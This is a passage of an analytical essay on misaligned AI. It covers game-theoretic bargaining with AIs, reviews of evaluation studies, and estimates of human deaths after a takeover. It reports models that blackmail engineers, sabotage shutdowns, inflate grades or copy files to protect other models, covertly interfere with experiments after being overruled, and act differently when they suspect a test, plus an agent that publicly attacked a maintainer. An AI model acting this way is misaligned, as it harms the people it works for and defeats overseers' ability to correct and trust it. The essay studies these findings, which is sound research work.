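The more trade the two sides expect, the less they need to trust each other. With 1,667 trades ahead, each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other would cooperate. If future trade were worth 10,000 to each, they would only have to be 17% sure.

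Patience matters too. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That holds only if the discount is small enough. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth 3,000, so no number of them can reach 5,000. If each counts for 0.05% less, they are worth 6,000, so enough of them can.

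The model also assumes that a side that trades for a while and then attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, which leaves out its earlier profits. A real AI could keep those profits and might have used them to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein would make AIs' rights conditional on not using their wealth to increase their ability to harm people, but this would help only while people could detect and punish breaches.

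Another weakness is that the original dilemma has one round, while AI companies and their systems deal with each other every day. By the time a conflict was possible, AIs might be running much of the economy, and an attack would then destroy more of what the attacker wanted. If that reduced the value of a surprise attack from 5,000 to 2,500, ignoring a peaceful opponent would be better than attacking it, even without any new rights.

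The model also treats all people as one player and all AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets the benefit of shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone else shares the risk that it will retaliate. They reply that copies of the first such AI might have the same goals and act as one. If there were a hundred independent AIs, each with a 1% chance of deciding to attack, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so. A lone attacker would be easier to defeat, but it could still destroy the trust the others relied on.

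The most serious limit is that rights may not restrain a much stronger AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that people can't cooperate with an AI that can win easily and needs nothing from them. They expect comparative advantage to postpone that point, perhaps for a long time. But the factory AI could gain more by taking the electrician's land than by trading with her, and an AI that no court can punish has little reason to respect her property rights.

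### The terms of a settlement

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, is more hopeful than Goldstein about bargaining. Barnett (2024) wrote in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an online post sharing an early version of Salib and Goldstein's article, that the article matched many of his own thoughts. He thinks a misaligned AI would more likely negotiate than fight, because fighting usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. He sees no good reason to expect the usual causes of war between rational parties to apply to AIs and people. He still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if AI transforms the world this century.

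One of Fearon's causes of war is a dispute over something that can't be divided, such as a holy site. Barnett seems right that this cause wouldn't apply to AIs and people, since they could divide land, energy and computers in any proportion. He is less convincing on commitment, because people would have to trust AIs to keep agreements even as the AIs grew more powerful.

Even if Barnett is right that the two sides would reach a settlement, it might be very bad for people. The AIs would not accept less than they expected to get by fighting, so people could get only what was left. Suppose the AIs had a 95% chance of winning everything and would lose 2% of the total in the fighting. They would demand at least 93%, leaving people with at most 7%. Just housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take about 5% of the world's land, and farming uses about a third. People might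 therefore prefer a deal to a war even if the deal left them without enough to eat.

Barnett thinks people might be well off even with a very small share of the economy. That could be true if AIs had made the world much richer, since a tiny share of a large enough economy can be worth more than all of today's. But people would need food from the first year, when an AI in a hurry to expand might most want the land used to grow it.

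People could get better terms by increasing what the AIs would lose in a fight. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. If it raised the AIs' losses from 2 to 30, they would accept as little as 65, and people could keep up to 35. The AIs would have to believe that the system worked and that they couldn't disable it first. Everyone would also face the risk that it went off by mistake.

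None of this helps once the AIs can win with almost no losses. If they had a 99.9% chance of victory and expected to lose 0.1 by fighting, they would accept no less than 99.8 of the 100 at stake. Goldstein says the model does not apply to a contest as unequal as the one between people and the ants whose hill they step on. At present the inequality favors people, because a company can delete an AI without offering it anything. Bargaining matters in the period between these two extremes, which could be short if AI research keeps accelerating.

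## How do current AI systems treat people who stand in the way of a task?

Most of what researchers know about how current AI models treat people who get in their way comes from staged tests, such as ones in which a company pretends it is about to delete the model. Researchers give a language model a job and the means to send emails, edit files or run commands. They then add a person or an instruction that would stop the model from finishing, and count how often it interferes.

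### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The model learned from them that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* that in most runs the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

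Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, and called the behaviour "agentic misalignment". Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Most models would let the executive die if the executive was going to replace them and had plans that conflicted with their assigned goal. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would set up current models that way.

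The rates are high partly because the researchers left out other options. Anthropic says it deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real job usually offers some other way forward. A model facing certain replacement has little to lose by making a threat, so the result is much weaker evidence of how a model would act if it had an acceptable peaceful option.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, criticises this style of research and compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Trainers reported that the apes were signing remarkable sentences, until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. A story that supplies an affair and closes off every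 other option may prompt blackmail in much the same way. Summerfield and colleagues add that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being dangerous off stage.

The comparison with an actor suits chatbots better than agents. An agent playing a blackmailer may have a working email account, and its threat would harm the recipient just as much as if the model weren't playing a part. The role-playing objection still undermines any estimate of how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

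Some evidence directly supports the role-play explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on the fiction about AIs in its training data.

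The wording of the goal also affects how models behave. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being* (Kahn, 2026) describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study, which found that earlier blackmail scenarios had often stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself fell to almost nothing. The researchers also noted that businesses almost never include such language in their prompts.

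### Switching a model off halfway through

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In the trials, a model is solving maths problems on a computer when it learns that the machine will shut down before the model can submit its answers. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish.

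How often the models interfered varied widely between models and depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%) even when explicitly told not to. Models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message. This is a problem for developers, who often put their most important rules in the system prompt.

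A study of this size answers the complaint that the evidence is anecdotal, but it doesn't explain why the models resisted. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tests one explanation. The company's interpretability team ran several versions of a similar test 1,000 times each, varying the wording and the timing of the shutdown. The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, a stricter standard than counting only successful sabotage.

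| Version of the test | How often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with a statement that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original wording, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

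Google DeepMind concludes that the instructions were ambiguous, because the user asked the model to finish the maths and to accept a shutdown without saying which mattered more. With DeepMind's clarified wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. In a smaller, one-week project published by the course provider BlueDot, o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with the original wording and never with DeepMind's.

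Calling the instruction ambiguous may be too generous, though. The original prompt in BlueDot's project already included an instruction to allow the shutdown even if the model had not finished, which most people would consider clear. The model seems to have given the task more weight than that instruction until the prompt explicitly gave the instruction priority.

A desire to survive doesn't easily explain the last two rows of the table. A model that valued its own existence should have resisted most when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and it should have resisted as much after finishing the maths as before. Instead the model behaved like the AI that only had to get a shipment out by noon and lost nothing if someone switched it off at one o'clock.

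Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, if a company shut down a million agents, about 3,000 could resist. Google DeepMind accepts that resistance could return in a larger sample or a modified test, and it doesn't present its wording as a general solution.

Gemini may also have interpreted the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. Its written reasoning included this possibility in a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the first version, and in 89% of the rarer failures with the second.

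Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested a language model that could see a person, whereas in the maths tests the only sign of a person is the text of a prompt. The model controlled a robot dog, saw through its camera, and patrolled a room with a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When it saw someone press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation.

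Ten trials are too few to show that the physical robot was safer, because the result fits any true rate between about 11% and 60%. Palisade Research mentions changes to the robot's code as an example of resistance and describes no action against the person. The model didn't need to do anything to the person who pressed the button to get around it.

### Defying people to protect another AI

A model can also disobey people when its own task and its own survival aren't at stake. For *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested models in a fictional AI company, where one model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that contained that model. If the first model did its job properly, the company would shut the other one down. Nobody asked the first model to prevent the shutdown. The prompts didn't stress the importance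 of the task, so the explanation from the March DeepMind study doesn't apply.

All eight models in the study protected the other model at least some of the time. They inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown, copied it to another server, or graded honestly only when they believed people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials if its records showed that the two models had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

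Some models also protected themselves more when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of those trials, compared with 1% when it was alone.

Loyalty among AI systems would be alarming because it would make it easier for them to work together against people. But *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, makes loyalty a less likely explanation for why models bend the rules for other AIs. In one version, the subject being graded was a human employee who would lose her job over a low score. The four models tested this way bent the rules for her about as much as they did for an AI.

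The models were willing to defy the person giving the orders, but they would do it for a human colleague too. They may dislike harming anyone they have a record of working with, or they may be copying the way people cover for each other. Either explanation is less sinister than solidarity among machines, but the behavior is still a problem for a company that wants an honest grade.

The replication also shows that these figures can be unstable. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, they couldn't reproduce their own results, possibly because Google had changed something in the service. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peer more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

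Confusion about the instructions explains little of this behaviour, at least in Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the transcripts where the model misbehaved, its written reasoning included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a justification for going ahead.

### When the efficient option hurts someone

People can be in the way without trying to stop anything, like those who live downstream of a factory that poisons a river. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,440 short management problems. In 1,428 of them, the option that meets the target harms people. For example, a model running a farm must choose between an option that meets its target but causes minor injuries to some of the workers and a safe option that misses the target. In the other 1,012, the harm falls on cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and a sensible manager would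 accept it.

| Model | Chose the option that spared people | Accepted damage to objects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23% |

The combined score is a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of the other figures is low, so excessive concern for furniture lowers it as much as indifference to injured workers does. Workers would be safest with Claude Sonnet 4. But a model that gives up its target to save a cheap chair may be avoiding anything the prompt describes as harmful, rather than giving people special weight.

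The models that hurt people recognized the harm. When Simhi and colleagues asked them about it directly, their judgments matched those of human raters. All the models became more careful as the share of people affected rose. The size of the benefit made little difference to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but it influenced the others. That is roughly what we would expect from an AI that weighs harm against other considerations instead of following a rule against it. Adding wording that stressed the goal lowered some models' safety scores by more than ten percentage points.

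These problems are artificial in some of the same ways as the blackmail test. They offer only two options, count a refusal as a wrong answer, and often mention that competitors already do the harmful thing. The harms are also fairly mild. Human raters gave the harmful options an average of 2.9 on a scale where 1 means much more harmful than the alternative and 4 means no difference. A low score on these problems shows that a model will accept modest harm to people to get a better result, but it doesn't show that the model would accept serious harm.

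### Have newer models improved?

Claude has improved on the original blackmail test. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has achieved a perfect score on it.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations similar to those in three tests of misbehaviour. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons. They then got the same improvement with far less data by training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

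Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence, however, because Anthropic trained the model on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5, the only other released model trained this way, almost stopped blackmailing people but still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic itself did not trust the test for Haiku 4.5. It withheld the full results because the model so often remarked that it was in a test, according to a passage of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) quoted by Willison (2025).

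Later Claude models reached perfect scores without that training, which makes their results more convincing. But the blackmail scenario has been public since 2025, so newer models' training data could include descriptions of it.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for new failures. In one scenario, a model runs experiments for a fictional research project. It has objected to the next experiment on ethical grounds, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted where it can post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly in a total of 200 runs.

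Open interference was much more common than secret sabotage. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, but both models told the team. This is a milder failure because a project lead who knows about the interference can reverse it, although the model is still overriding the person in charge.

In a different scenario, GPT-5.5 found that the founder it worked for was misleading investors. In one run, after the founder had told it to stop taking actions, it warned the investors while he was away. An honest employee might do the same, so it is hard to decide what a perfect score on such a test would be.

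Lynch and colleagues caution against using these results to rank models. They were searching for failures and refined this scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models might fail more often in a scenario refined on those models instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a broader audit by Google, reports much lower rates. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of simulated jobs, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried harder to provoke them. In one job, a model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) reduced the rate of sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. The threat of replacement therefore affected behaviour here, though it had no effect in the maths test once the priorities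 were clear. The audit attributes much of Gemini's misbehaviour to role-play and an excessive focus on goals, and a sentence as dramatic as the one about wiping the weights could encourage either.

OpenAI also reports a large improvement on a test inspired by a real incident. *Peer preservation in LLMs* describes how OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and built a message board where they helped one another. The company then tested whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the public version's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

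Anthropic's overall risk ratings have not fallen along with its models' blackmail rates. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties, and noted that the company had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, a more capable model, as very low. By November, Anthropic rated the risk of the new Fable and Mythos 5.2 as "low", according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which tentatively agrees with the rating. A more capable model can pose more risk even if it misbehaves less often.

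Newer models are also more likely to act on a suspicion that they are being tested. In automated audits, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The system card gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Google found that Gemini usually behaves better when it recognises a test, but sometimes behaves worse because it concludes that the researchers want to see how well it can deceive them.

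On the tests that developers have repeated, rates have fallen sharply, in some cases to zero. It is less clear how much the models' behavior in real use has improved. After a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

### People who got in the way outside the laboratory

When Anthropic published its study of the 16 models in 2025, it said it had not seen agentic misalignment when people used Claude for real work. In 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions on someone's computer, submitted code to the plotting library matplotlib. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind, as Lynch and colleagues recount.

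This case resembles the blackmail test more closely than the critics might have expected, since a person blocked a task and the agent tried to coerce him. Unlike the models in the test, the agent had plenty of harmless options, such as improving the code or working on something else. We can't tell from one incident how often agents behave this way, or how much the person who set up this agent had encouraged it.

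*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. The centre found 698 cases, about one in 260, in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. This category is broad enough to include cases in which nobody was in the way, so the share in which a system worked against a person to finish a task must be smaller.

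### Blocked tasks and long-term plans

In the online discussion of DeepMind's maths test, one commenter argued that the ambiguity explanation overlooks the model's interesting inference that a shutdown would stop it from finishing. Instrumental convergence rests on the same reasoning. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning in this case, but the commenter expected it to have more influence as companies train models on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could forbid every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

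A member of the DeepMind team replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The team member thought the narrow kind, together with a tendency to follow instructions, fully explained the results. The commenter saw no real difference, because a model that reasons this way about one task need only notice that the same reasoning applies to others.

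Both accounts fit the data, and the narrow kind is enough to endanger a person who blocks a task if the agent has the means to harm her. Gaining lasting power over people would also require a goal that outlasts the task. The blackmail and shutdown tests give a model no chance to pursue such a goal, because each run ends after one job and the model can't save money, recruit allies or keep its access for later.

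Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*. They gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's real alignment research codebases, where a model with its own goals would have reason to tamper with safeguards. In one task, the model reviews an upgrade to a system that monitors models like itself for scheming. Nothing in the situation threatens the model or pushes it to act.

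The Gemini models did not scheme under realistic conditions. They sometimes schemed when the prompt encouraged them to act on their own initiative or gave them a hidden goal, such as winning legal personhood for language models. So these models can treat human oversight as an obstacle if someone gives them a larger goal. The test can't show whether future training will produce such a goal by accident, and a model that already had one might leave the safeguards alone until it had a better chance of success.

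## Would an AI that had taken over keep people alive?

Suppose a misaligned AI has taken over. It holds effectively all power, its machines can do every repair, and nobody can force it to bargain. Whether people survive then depends on how much the AI would have to give up to spare them, and whether it cares enough to do so.

In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if an AI took over, about half of the people alive at the time would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He called the topic very speculative and described the notes as low-effort.

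Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if the AI rewires their brains so that they approve of it, or copies their minds into a computer in a way they would object to on reflection, but not if they agree to live on as software.

### Three ways for people to die

An AI could kill people during the takeover itself because their deaths would help it win or stay in power. Failed attempts by earlier AIs could also kill many. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill almost nobody or most of humanity, and that a weaker AI would probably kill more people because it would have fewer other ways to make victory likely. People who stage coups have a reason to limit the killing, since they want a population to rule afterwards. An AI would have a similar reason only while it needed workers or human allies.

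People could also die from what the AI builds after taking over. Greenblatt expects that an AI with full power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or consumed the biosphere for materials. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, finds it much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate than that people would freeze because an AI had enclosed the Sun.

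Finally, an AI might want to harm people. People feature so heavily in its training that it could develop strong preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

### Adding up the guesses

| Route | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
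| Active wish to harm | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which gives the total:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Industrial expansion accounts for more of the extinction risk than the other two routes together. Greenblatt's estimate for it depends mainly on two guesses. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 15% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The chance of a strong enough motive is therefore 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. He raises this a little because some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which leaves a chance of about 25% that a high fraction of people die this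 way.

A reader who replied to the notes shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but gave only a 10 to 15% chance that the AI would care even a little. Changing this estimate alone from 85% to 15% lowers the chance that a slight motive saves people to 13% and reverses the conclusion, because expansion would then probably kill most of them.

In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%.

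### What a month's delay would cost

Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume building. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

A delay costs the AI the distant galaxies that the expanding universe carries out of range in the meantime. Something that left Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the distance, so the share of the reachable universe that the AI loses in a year is about

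3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

With a month's delay, the AI would lose about one part in 66 billion of the region it could reach, which fits Greenblatt's estimate of "well less than one billionth". The loss is still enormous in absolute terms, because that region contains some 20 billion galaxies. The AI would lose about a third of a galaxy, or around 30 billion stars at a hundred billion stars per galaxy. That is nearly four stars for every person alive.

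Whether slight concern for people would be enough for an AI to accept this loss depends on how the concern works. Greenblatt and Christiano imagine an AI that would give up a tiny fraction of its resources to spare people, however much it had. An AI willing to give up a billionth could accept a delay of five and a half years, and one willing to give up a trillionth could accept two days.

An AI might instead place a fixed value on each life. The reader who disagreed with Greenblatt imagined one that valued a life at a thousandth of what it could do with a star, and suggested that it would slow its expansion to spare people. Eight billion lives would be worth eight million stars to this AI, so it would give up the whole solar system to save them. But it would lose about 11,000 stars for each second it waited, so it would wait only about twelve minutes.

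### Impatience, races and neglect

Even an AI willing to give up a billionth of everything might not save people if it were impatient. If it valued each year 1% less than the one before, it would judge that a month's delay loses about one part in 1,200 of the total value. That is roughly 55 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely.

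An AI competing with other AIs could also lose more by keeping people alive. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every year, and one stops for a month to move people into shelters. Its rival ends up 6% ahead and keeps that lead, so the AI that stopped gets 48.6% of the total instead of 50%. That loss is millions of times more than a billionth of the total, and in a war the AI that fell behind might lose everything. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

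The AIs could avoid this by agreeing that they will all spare people, since none would then fall behind. Soares doesn't expect a long fight over resources anyway, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, competition between AIs puts people in less danger than Christiano believes, although Soares is the more pessimistic of the two overall.

Greenblatt also allows that an AI might slightly prefer people to live but never act on that preference. Human organisations are bad at handling minor priorities that take little effort but are unrelated to their main work. Every director of a mining company might be willing to pay a dollar to save a rare snail, and the company might still bury it because moving snails was nobody's job. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI capable of running a huge industrial expansion.

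### Seventy-seven dollars

Some people argue that an AI would leave the Earth alone even if it didn't care about people, because space offers much more. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* makes a version of this argument, in which AI does best in a cold vacuum and has no reason to compete with people for their planet.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky replies by imagining an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap for it would give up that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but that doesn't mean he will send it to anyone who asks. If he spent it on a particular cookie, his wanting the cookie would explain the purchase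 far better than his wealth would.

In practice the gap would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. If the AI instead left a permanent gap along the whole orbit, it would lose about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light, the same share as $7 million is of Arnault's fortune.

Yudkowsky stresses that he is refuting only the claim that an uncaring AI would be safe because the solar system is big. He seems right about that, and Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them all. Yudkowsky also notes that an AI that did care wouldn't need a big solar system to keep people alive. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. How likely an AI is to care at all remains in dispute.

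### Is slight concern hard to produce?

Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, if that care has to last as the AI becomes far more capable and thinks its goals through. *Niceness is unnatural* gives a possible reason, which is that human niceness depends on many details of how people came to be. A very different mind would probably differ in those details and end up with something people wouldn't recognise as niceness.

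*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that far more of the possible futures lack a flourishing human civilisation than contain one. That count alone doesn't show that a future with one is unlikely, because training makes some preferences more likely than others.

Christiano objected that Soares should have asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, even a very faint preference for or against people would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

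The two continued the argument in an exchange reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly*. Christiano estimated that people would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less, especially since they learn by imitating people and do well in training by being kind or seeming kind. At least a trillionth of an AI's preferences are also more likely to be kind if those preferences are a jumble of many loosely related parts.

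He found one counterargument persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and most would end badly for people. For example, an AI might grant every wish, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. Teenagers might use their wishes to commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy. Christiano answered that someone who tries to help and finds that the recipients hate it will normally try something else. He added that an AI wouldn't need a perfect theory of human wishes to learn that people would rather not die.

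Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, suspected that an AI's kindness would change as the AI reflected on it, until the AI saw no reason to favour the people who happened to be alive over other minds it could create.

Christiano's answer works well against the worry about an AI that tries to help people but does it clumsily. It is weaker against the AI Habryka describes, which would know exactly what people wanted but no longer give their wishes any special weight. Tests of current models support Christiano to some extent, since several models gave up their targets to spare people from harm. But these tests can't show whether a far more capable system would still have that concern for people.

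The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that an AI with accidental goals would warp existing people into something it preferred, rather than kill them.

### Paying an AI to spare people

Even an AI that cared nothing for people might keep them alive if somebody else offered it something in return. Greenblatt gives the example of aliens that the AI might meet later. He also includes "acausal trade", in which two parties that can't communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same.

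Christiano suggests, for example, that a civilisation that kept control of its own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really taken over might then spare people because it couldn't rule out being in such a simulation, much as some current models behave better when they suspect they are being tested.

Habryka finds arguments of this kind stronger than the argument from kindness. But he points out that people can trade only if they had some chance of solving alignment, since otherwise they would never control anything worth offering. The reader who put a 1% chance on kindness put 5 to 10% on trade with aliens. Soares accepts that an AI might store people's minds and sell them to aliens, but says that people who ask why an AI would kill us usually want to know why it wouldn't just leave us alone.

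Greenblatt thinks a tiny fraction of these outside parties could be enough to save people, provided the AI takes such deals seriously. Nobody can test this today, and it contributes to the 85% on which his estimate depends.

### Alive, but not free

Survival could take several forms, and those that require the fewest resources are hard to distinguish from death. The table's resource estimates for the first three forms follow Greenblatt's guesses.

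| Outcome | What people would have | Cost to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved Earth | A habitable planet under the AI's control | Probably under a billionth of its resources |
| Shelters | Life in closed habitats while industry destroys the world outside | Less than preserving the Earth |
| Uploads | Life as software, after the AI scans their brains | Perhaps a trillionth, or less |
| Stored scans | Nothing, unless the AI or a buyer runs them later | Less still |

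An AI that barely cared about people would have reason to choose an option that uses fewer resources, such as storing people instead of keeping them alive. Christiano accepts that this difference matters if the AI will use only a trillionth of its resources on people, but he doesn't think people have to die if it will use a billionth. Soares says most people would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and the AI kept a backup.

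*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a gentler possibility. A superintelligence that chose to keep humanity could arrange people's future about as well as possible within the resources it allowed them, but they could never exceed those limits. The factory's electrician might have a comfortable house, good health and no need to work, but her descendants could never settle another star without permission, and they could do nothing if the AI changed its mind about them.

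People who disagree about the death toll mostly agree that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe even if many people survived. Greenblatt expects that a future under misaligned AI would probably be much less good than one that people controlled. He doesn't think the difference between 25% and 90% of people dying should change anyone's actions much. Christiano considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he wants humanity to build an excellent civilisation as well as survive. Even *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, which puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI at 2.6%, defines doom as AI "killing or disempowering everyone".

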